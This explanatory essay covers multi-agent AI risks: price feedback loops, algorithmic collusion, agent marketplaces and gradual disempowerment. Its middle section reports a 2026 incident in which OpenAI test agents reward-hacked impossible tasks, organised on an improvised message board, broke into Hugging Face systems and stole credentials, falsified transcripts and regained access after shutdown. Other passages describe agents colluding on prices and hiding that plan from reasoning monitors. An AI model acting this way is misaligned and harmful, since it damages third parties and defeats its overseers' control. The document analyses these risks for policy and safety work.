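Using different models would reduce the correlation but not remove it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that agents can also act together because they respond to the same signals. They might also read the same poisoned page. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions for other agents. Agents can also mislead one another. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

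In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and amplify market stress. The Bank of England issued a similar warning in 2025. Both warnings concern what could happen and do not measure r. People also make correlated mistakes, as fashions and investment bubbles show, so agents would make prices less informative only if their errors were larger or more alike than those of the people they replaced.

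### When every shopper switches at once

Reid and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could arise in a market with a few sellers and many shopping agents, such as insurance or household energy. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents, each looking for the best deal for its owner, switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to whichever rival is now cheapest, and that rival then raises its price too.

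Whether the swings grow depends on how strongly both sides react. Suppose two energy companies normally have 5,000 customers each and charge the same price. Each company charges $1 more than normal for every 1,000 customers it has above 5,000, and $1 less for every 1,000 below. If one company becomes $1 cheaper than the other and 250 customers switch to it, it raises its price to 25 cents above normal and its rival drops to 25 cents below, so the first company is now 50 cents more expensive. Each round multiplies the price gap by −k, where k = 0.5, so after ten rounds the gap is about a tenth of a cent.

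If agents make switching so easy that 600 customers move for each dollar of difference, k is 1.2. After ten rounds the gap is about $6. Soon afterwards every customer is switching, so the swings stop growing, but they don't die out. Each company is $10 cheaper than its rival in one round and $10 more expensive in the next.

Reid and colleagues propose slowing such loops with mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction. In this example, making everyone wait a week would give companies and regulators more time to react, but k would still be 1.2, so with the delay alone the swings would still grow, only more slowly. Staggering the switches works better. If only half the customers can reconsider in each round, the others stay put and the deviation is multiplied by −0.1 instead of −1.2, so it dies out almost at once. Annual contracts that end on different dates already have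 this effect.

Reid and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers that limit or pause switching when too many agents move together. Somebody would have to monitor the whole market to know when to use them, since each company sees only its own customers. The trigger would also have to be designed carefully, because agents that knew switching would stop after the first 1,000 customers would have a reason to rush. In a related proposal for shared resources, Reid and colleagues want to keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't game them.

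The loop is so far hypothetical, and it depends on sellers raising prices when they gain customers. An energy company might do so if it has to buy extra power at short notice. A software company whose cost per customer falls as it grows might instead cut its price further, which would attract even more customers. Agents would then all end up with the same seller instead of moving back and forth. Hadfield and Koh expect a similar tendency towards concentration if AI agents make firms' costs fall as they grow.

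### Prices that settle too high

Pricing programs can also harm customers by keeping prices stable and high. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $100 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $180 a day until its rival responds, after which both charge a low price and each earns $60 a day. If the rival takes a day to respond, the price cut brings in an extra $80 before the losses begin. If the rival's program responds within an hour, the cut brings in only about $3 extra. The faster the response, the less reason either station has to cut its price, so the high price persists.

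Programs can learn such behaviour without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. The high price was a stable equilibrium because, when one program cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to high prices.

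Critics doubted that this would matter outside the laboratory, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Language models, however, come already trained. In experiments by Sara Fish and two co-authors (2024), pricing agents built on language models quickly reached high prices, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. These markets were also simulated, so they left out much of what real sellers face, such as new competitors attracted by high profits.

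The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three co-authors (2024) found that in markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted it. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36%. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre (an invented figure), drivers would pay about 3 cents more per litre. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so Assad and her co-authors inferred it from changes in the stations' pricing, which makes the result less certain than if the adoption dates were known.

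Economists also disagree about why programs settle on high prices. Hadfield and Koh describe research by Abada and Lambin suggesting that the programs may explore too little. A program might try a low price on a day when a storm keeps customers at home, record a poor result and never try that price again. If its rival makes a similar mistake, both keep their prices high without any threat of a price war. Making the programs explore more lowered prices in that study. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that simulated trading programs similarly learned to avoid aggressive trading after random noise had made it look unprofitable.

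The explanation matters because more capable agents, by learning better, could lower prices that are high because of too little exploration, but raise those that are high because of a credible threat to retaliate.

Copying could make high prices easier to sustain. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer might profit by selling rival firms agents that work well together to keep prices high. They also discuss agents that can read one another's code. Such an agent could follow the rule "charge the high price if my rival's code is the same as mine, and the low price otherwise". If two sellers both use it, neither gains by switching to an agent that undercuts, because the rival will see the change and lower its own price before making a sale. In theory, this works even if the sellers compete only once and can't punish undercutting with a later price war.

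Such cooperation is hard to detect because there may be no messages to intercept. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring agents' written reasoning, but they warn that training agents not to reveal plans to collude may teach them to hide such plans. The firms that own the agents profit from high prices, so they have little reason to look for the problem unless the rules require it. A marketplace could instead watch for prices that rise together, but it would have to distinguish collusion from ordinary changes in cost. Petrol stations, for example, all raise their prices when oil becomes more expensive.

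### Experiments with markets of agents

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Because the models share this bias, it does not average out across agents. It would also reward sellers for investing in speed instead of quality, as happened in financial trading.

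Bargaining experiments give mixed results. Hadfield and Koh cite one in which language models bargained much as economic theory predicts, and another, by Zhu and others (2025), that found large differences in how well agents negotiated. People with weaker agents could consistently pay more, even in a stable market. Owners might then give their agents tougher instructions. A tougher agent would get its owner a better deal if the other side gave way, but two very tough agents could reject a deal that would have benefited both owners. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible race to the bottom.

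Agents can also ruin a resource they share. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and others in which language models managed resources such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Even slight overuse can be enough to do this. Suppose a lake starts with 100 fish, the most it can hold, and the number left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 fish each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the lake has 80 fish at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents catch them all. A price or a quota would prevent this, as it has in many human fisheries, but somebody has to set and enforce it.

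These experiments show what agents can do under particular rules and instructions, but not how often they will act alike in a real market, and newer models may behave differently. Payment records could soon provide better evidence. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks see that an agent made a purchase. With enough records, economists could compare how many agents and how many people switch after the same price change, and estimate k before the swings became large.

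## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found each other, exchanged messages and pursued a plan that nobody had given them. Investigators could later follow how the plan spread by reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

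On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, covers what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report.

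### From the first alert to public disclosure

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks them to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them ended up on an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

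| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
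| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

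Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf, quoted in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, says the security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was not an ordinary human attack. The team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety restrictions hindered the analysis, so it switched to an open model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

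OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in nine days after it happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it found the message board then in use.

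The damage was limited, but the agents had enough access to do much more. They ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Wolf says they stole no critical data. The agents also proposed a change to the company's private code, but it never reached the product. Agents also used accounts or systems belonging to customers of at least two other services without permission.

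### A mistaken idea about the scoring

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers even for impossible tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool the scorer.

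OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack resulted largely from a mistake that hundreds of them shared. This is a real example of correlated errors, though the agents' common training may not be the only cause, since they had also read the same paper about the test and repeated its claims to one another.

OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for the solutions, but both motives were present. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

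Nobody has found evidence that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers but kept using its stolen access.

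### How one agent's course spread to others

In the three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 400 an hour. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages in total, so the pace had dropped to about 255 an hour in the second three hours. Many more agents arrived on 10 and 11 July, after OpenAI launched more sets of them.

The attack itself spread much faster. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. At about 04:40 UTC, one of them found a way to obtain internal data, and another soon confirmed it. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects, and the share taking part rose to over 90%, although some may have joined only briefly. More agents joined between 8 and 9 a.m. than in any other hour.

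Shared training probably made this easier. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate and training had then reinforced the habit. The more serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply in one of the training runs behind the model. Every copy of the model started with any habits the model had acquired this way.

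Similarity may also have helped the agents understand one another. Their messages were often so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents responded appropriately at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies working on similar tasks shared enough context to understand them. Agents also shared discoveries freely, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. A human organisation would normally have to pay or persuade people to take that risk.

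However, the agents' circumstances were as similar as their training. The 22% of tasks that were unsolved made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, joined too. The 95% figure doesn't show that the research model was more likely to join, because most of the agents in the test may also have been running it. A controlled experiment could give different models the same impossible tasks and a simulated message board, then compare how many joined when the others on the board were copies of themselves and when they were other models.

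The agents were not always well organised. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Some overwrote other agents' work. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

### Whether the attack was still growing

The number of participants was close to its limit by the afternoon of 11 July, because nine in ten agents on the board had already joined. It could grow by more than another ninth only if OpenAI launched more agents. But the agents' access to Hugging Face's systems was still growing. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of its infrastructure to holding administrator-level access in several.

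At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know which. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It had produced little useful information about the scorer, so the agents might have abandoned it anyway, but nobody can tell because so many stopped at once.

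On 19 July, agents running a different internal model at OpenAI found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. Ending the original runs had not been enough to stop the activity, because later agents could continue from where those runs had stopped. The independent investigation did not cover these events.

The investigators also could not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full investigation to establish both and to judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all of them apparently small tests. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6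 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Those agents made several errors that the investigators took some time to notice.

### Containment, pauses and official responses

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more version to shut down.

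Wider pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

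These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

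Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new defences. The models found several ways out, which OpenAI says it fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had reported further weaknesses the day before. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

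Governments have so far done more to investigate than to set binding rules. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with a letter to OpenAI on 9 September (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 September, he argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

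Courts may impose stronger limits. An advocacy group sued on 29 September for an order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". California sued the company in November. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, citing NBC News, the state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these allegations yet. If developers had to pay for such incidents, they would have more reason to stop a suspicious test early, even if that delayed a model.

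### What the attack implies for larger deployments

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". One important fact supporting her concern is that OpenAI had built and trained these agents but did not foresee that hundreds of them would organise themselves. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work, and companies want agents that can work for longer.

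However, the test was unlike normal use because it combined impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's standard instructions and software for customers made agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

A reduction of that size might not be enough in a large deployment. Suppose that one agent in 100,000 starts a message board like the one in July (an invented figure). The chance that at least one agent does so is about 26% among 30,000 agents and nearly 100% among a million. The outcome then depends on the loop gain, meaning the average number of further agents that each participant draws in. If it is above one, the activity spreads until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. To show that July was a preview of larger deployments, Cotra's side would need evidence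 that agents with ordinary tasks and normal safeguards also follow one another in this way.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is much less worried. In Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), he puts the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at close to zero. Exame notes that this is a personal estimate and that such a risk can't be calculated from the attack. A better reason for calm is that Hugging Face stopped the attack within about two and a half days, recovered, and helped expose weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed.

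That is reassuring about larger deployments only if somebody can stop the next group before it does serious harm. In July, the rush to join peaked about four hours after the breakthrough. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would be fast enough if staff acted on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June. The next target may also be a hospital or a small business where nobody watches the systems over a weekend.

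## Governments that no longer depend on their people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published in January 2025, describes how people could lose control of their societies even if agents never went far beyond their tasks the way those that attacked Hugging Face did. Companies, public offices and households would keep choosing agents over people because agents were cheaper or better, and people would lose a little influence each time.

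David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the co-authors, explained the part about government in an August 2025 interview with Wilbin. He thinks democracy spread more through competition than through moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. Governments have needed workers, officials, soldiers and taxpayers. Copyable agents could do the work of the first three, and taxes on the agents' owners could replace taxes on wages.

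Governments would have less financial reason to fund schools if AI agents pushed wages down. Suppose that spending $1,000 on a child's education raises her lifetime earnings by $5,000, and the government takes 30% of that in tax. It gets back $1,500, so it has a reason to fund schools even if its leaders don't care about children. If agents hold wages near the cost of compute, the same schooling might add only $1,000 to her earnings and $300 to tax revenue. The government would then keep the schools only if voters insisted or its leaders valued education for its own sake.

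### How one decline speeds another

Kulveit and his co-authors describe a scenario that covers the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people first lose jobs and then lose their say in what companies produce. In culture, agents make much of what people read and watch, and provide some of their companionship. At a 2025 workshop described in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented an empirical study of the risk that language models, by influencing what people write, could create a feedback loop that locks in a belief or value. In the scenario, government also relies more and more on AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the end point as an effective bureaucracy in which people have no way to take part.

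When people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too. Companies that own agents can pay for lobbying and media. People who get their news and companionship from AI may organise less, and a government that worries less about public opposition has less reason to tax those companies.

The paper does not estimate how strong these links are, but a small example shows why they matter. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one area costs them c points in each of the other two. The total loss from an initial loss of one point is then

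1/(1 − 2c)

At c = 0.3, the loss of influence is 2.5 points. At c = 0.5, it grows until people have no influence left. An economist who studied only the economy would miss the danger, because no area in this example directly affects itself.

### Carvalho's worst case

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely worst case in which a similar decline begins with concentrated production. In this scenario, governments want growth to pay for pensions and healthcare, and the United States wants to stay ahead of China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them and guard their secrets. With access to cheap capital, these companies buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and software firms. Customers who have already dismissed their staff can't easily refuse to pay when the price of agents rises. The AI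 companies then use their wealth to gain political power through donations and lobbying, or by threatening to withdraw their agents from a firm or even a whole country.

Cheap AI that anyone could develop would make this concentration less likely, but Carvalho thinks rich people might still stop needing anyone else's work. He imagines a family that owns a car factory, sells cars, employs people and buys food. The government taxes each of these transactions. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its house, the government has no sales or wages to tax.

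This example overstates how easily a family could be independent. A government could tax the land, the factory and the robots. The robots would also need chips, and Carvalho notes that one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors. A family that depends on that company has to trade with other people, so it has a reason to want courts and stable government.

The closest precedent he sees for this outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children, and attacked rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Communities lost skills they had practised for thousands of years, and young people lost adults they could learn from. This made it hard for them either to keep their old way of life or to succeed in the new economy.

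Carvalho fears that agents could destroy skills in a similar way by discouraging people from learning. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. If students respond by not learning to program, the successor might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Firms would then replace more programmers, which would discourage more students.

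The colonial comparison fits the loss of skills and role models better than it fits the cause of that loss, since colonial governments used force. Competition from machines can also build skills. Carvalho himself notes that after a program defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, other players learned by studying how such programs played. In 2023, one player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But people play Go for its own sake, whereas fewer will train for years in accounting if no employer will pay for it.

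### When rivals force a government's hand

A government that wants to treat its citizens well may still face pressure from less generous rivals. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed the history of this problem at the workshop, drawing on work with Allan Dafoe. According to notes by Schaeffer (2025), he argued that institutions affect both how well people live and how well their society competes. If a new technology makes a harsh form of government more competitive, other states may have to copy it or fall behind. *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and co-authors, sets out a theoretical model of this.

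Industrial technology mostly made states more dependent on their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago relays an argument that strong states needed skilled workers, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science to flourish. Even China's Communist Party has reason to allow some freedom to support Chinese science and start-ups. Suppose a state spends 30 units on health and education, and this raises its output by 40. Cutting that spending would weaken the state. But if AI agents produced the output instead, the state could spend the 30 units on weapons and data centres.

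Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied to MacInnes at the workshop. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can leave welfare intact under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states.

The earlier petrol station example suggests one way this might work. If two states can quickly see and match each other's weapons spending, neither gains much by cutting welfare to buy more weapons. With twenty states, each would have to watch nineteen others, and a state that was already losing might risk spending more on weapons anyway.

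The two-state case is relevant because the United States and China lead in AI. But such a balance protects citizens only against pressure from abroad, not against rulers who would rather spend the welfare budget on themselves.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AGI will remove powerful people's incentive to invest in everyone else, much as resource-rich states neglect their citizens today.

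The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil and democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to have more authoritarian governments, and not only in the Middle East. He found tentative support for three explanations. The first is that oil lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces demands for a say in government. The second is that it pays for security forces. The third is that it can make a country rich without moving many people into the industrial and service jobs in which they tend to press for democracy.

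Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many of their tests suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the whole period obscured a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and oil began to hinder democracy. If they are right, the political effect of AI agents will also depend on who receives the income from them.

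Norway is the best-known counterexample. It struck oil in 1969, more than fifty years after all adults had gained the vote, and has remained a stable democracy while its government collects much of the oil profits. This fits Ross's 2015 review, which concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power. Oil need not bring down an existing democracy. But Norwegians still work, pay tax on their wages and serve in the army, so Norway doesn't show whether a democracy can survive when its people's work has lost its value.

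The Gulf monarchies are a different kind of exception. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free schooling and healthcare but little power over the government. Foreigners do most of the work and have far fewer rights. Evidently, a government's need for people's work does not by itself determine how generous it is to them or what rights it grants them.

### Where rights came from

Some rulers in the past depended on workers without giving them rights. Feudal lords needed their peasants and forced them to work. In ancient Athens, slaves did much of the work and only citizens took part in politics. Workers gain power when they can refuse to work, leave or fight, and AI agents would mainly weaken the power that comes from refusing to work.

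Carvalho cites research on other reasons why elites shared power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate so that politicians would compete by offering public services instead of favours to a few. A divided elite could still have reasons to seek voters' support after agents take over most work.

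Fear of revolution is a less secure check on governments. People whose work isn't needed can still be dangerous if they riot, but only if the government can't control them. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. AI agents might carry out such an order unless their developers had designed them to refuse. Surveillance can also stop protests from forming. Carvalho cites a study which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduced further unrest.

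The need for labour doesn't easily explain pensions. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000, and Carvalho cites a study attributing the whole fall to Social Security, the public pension system. He thinks the system is financially unsustainable but that no government could abolish it. Retired people keep their pensions because they vote, although it helps that workers expect to retire too. The premise that governments look after people because they need their work is therefore only partly right. The stronger argument is that agents could weaken strikes, revolts and the tax base at the same time, leaving people more dependent on their votes.

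### Votes, loyal agents and shares

Voters could still elect governments that tax the owners of agents or break up their companies, though Carvalho expects those companies to resist. As wage-tax revenue fell, a government might have to bargain with them over tax and let them influence how it spent the money. But in his scenario the government also finances the companies, protects them and exempts them from rules, and it could threaten to stop. Whether it did would depend partly on elections and on whether agents had overwhelmed the courts with filings.

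Mass unemployment could also damage trust in democracy. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose during the eurozone crisis. All three remained democracies, but their governments still needed workers, so this too is only a partial test.

Another reply is that people would have capable agents of their own. The hopeful possibilities in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) include new ways to take part in democracy and oversee government. An agent could read a thousand-page budget overnight and tell its owner which clause would cost her money.

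Duvenaud answers that people could lose control even if every AI does exactly what it's told. A company's agents would be as loyal as a citizen's, and the company could afford more of them. If it spends $1 million a day on agents for lobbying, it outspends 10,000 citizens who each spend $10 a day by ten to one. A million citizens would outspend the company by the same margin, but only if their agents worked together. The argument Duvenaud is answering is therefore strongest if agents make it much easier for people to organise, and it also requires that the agents really are loyal. Carvalho warns that a company or government could secretly handicap the agents of people it disliked, who would find this hard to prove.

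Owning capital could replace wages as a source of both income and influence. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will entrench those who already hold power, so most people would need to acquire their share early. *Why UBI won’t save us from AI (and what might)* mentions "predistribution", or spreading AI tools and capital widely instead of relying only on later cash payments.

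But wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. In an example from Carvalho, an investor buys 51% of a company and has it buy 51% of ten others, each of which does the same with ten more. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. Millions of small shareholders could be entitled to the other 70% and still lose every vote.

Shares also have value only while the government protects property. After the workshop, Duvenaud wrote that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Small owners would be safest if a government could not take their shares without alarming large owners too.

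### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks scenarios of gradual decline leave out the most likely response, popular resistance. In his August 2026 paper, he criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios hardly notice what is happening and hardly ever form movements or fight back, although people often did so during earlier technological upheavals. Miranda Bogen of the AI Governance Lab likewise told Transformer that popular resistance often follows severe disruption, and that she expects events to develop "along different feedback loops, not progress in a straight line".

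In the small example above, suppose people win back 0.2 points in each area for every point they lose there. With c = 0.5, an initial loss of one point then leads to a total loss of 5 points instead of growing without limit, so even this much resistance can be decisive. However, Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be, and it would probably weaken as people lost jobs, money and political influence. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi largely accepts the paper's argument and says he knows of no good solution.

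Resistance could also destabilise society. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before it exists. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. A strike, for example, is powerful only while employers still need the strikers, so workers who expect agents to replace them within five years have a reason to strike now.

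## Attempts to describe a stable alternative

Workers would have less reason to strike in advance if somebody could describe a society in which copyable agents did most of the work and people still lived well. Several researchers have asked for such a description, some to learn what to aim for and others to challenge colleagues who expect little to change.

### Who asks for it

Duvenaud, Kulveit, Nora Ammann and Raymond Douglas organised a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" in July 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, includes the question "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that there was still "basically no plan or positive vision out there". He thought nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI, though he did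 not think doom was obvious. He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses.

The organisers again ask what "good stable states" people might hope to reach in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of the third workshop. The workshop took place in Berkeley in May 2026. Paul Christiano was due to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and David Krueger on how to pause AGI.

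These are questions for a new field of research, and they don't place a burden of proof on sceptics. Kulveit comes closer in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026). He asks economists who model the distant future whether the AIs in their models are agents, whether they own capital, and which system of government would fit the economy they describe. This is a modest demand, because these economists have already described part of that future and only need to fill in the rest. He also points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company, and that it lasts only while the state is able and willing to enforce it. An economist who assumes secure property has therefore already assumed something about politics.

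### Whether the demand is fair

The main argument for the demand is that nobody has tested the present order with such agents. Markets and governments have recovered from many shocks, but only while workers were scarce and took about twenty years to raise. If an airline wanted to fly an aircraft far higher than anyone had tested it, passengers would expect the airline to show that this was safe. By the same reasoning, the burden of showing that agents are safe falls mainly on the companies that deploy them and the governments that come to depend on them, rather than on people who merely doubt a forecast of breakdown.

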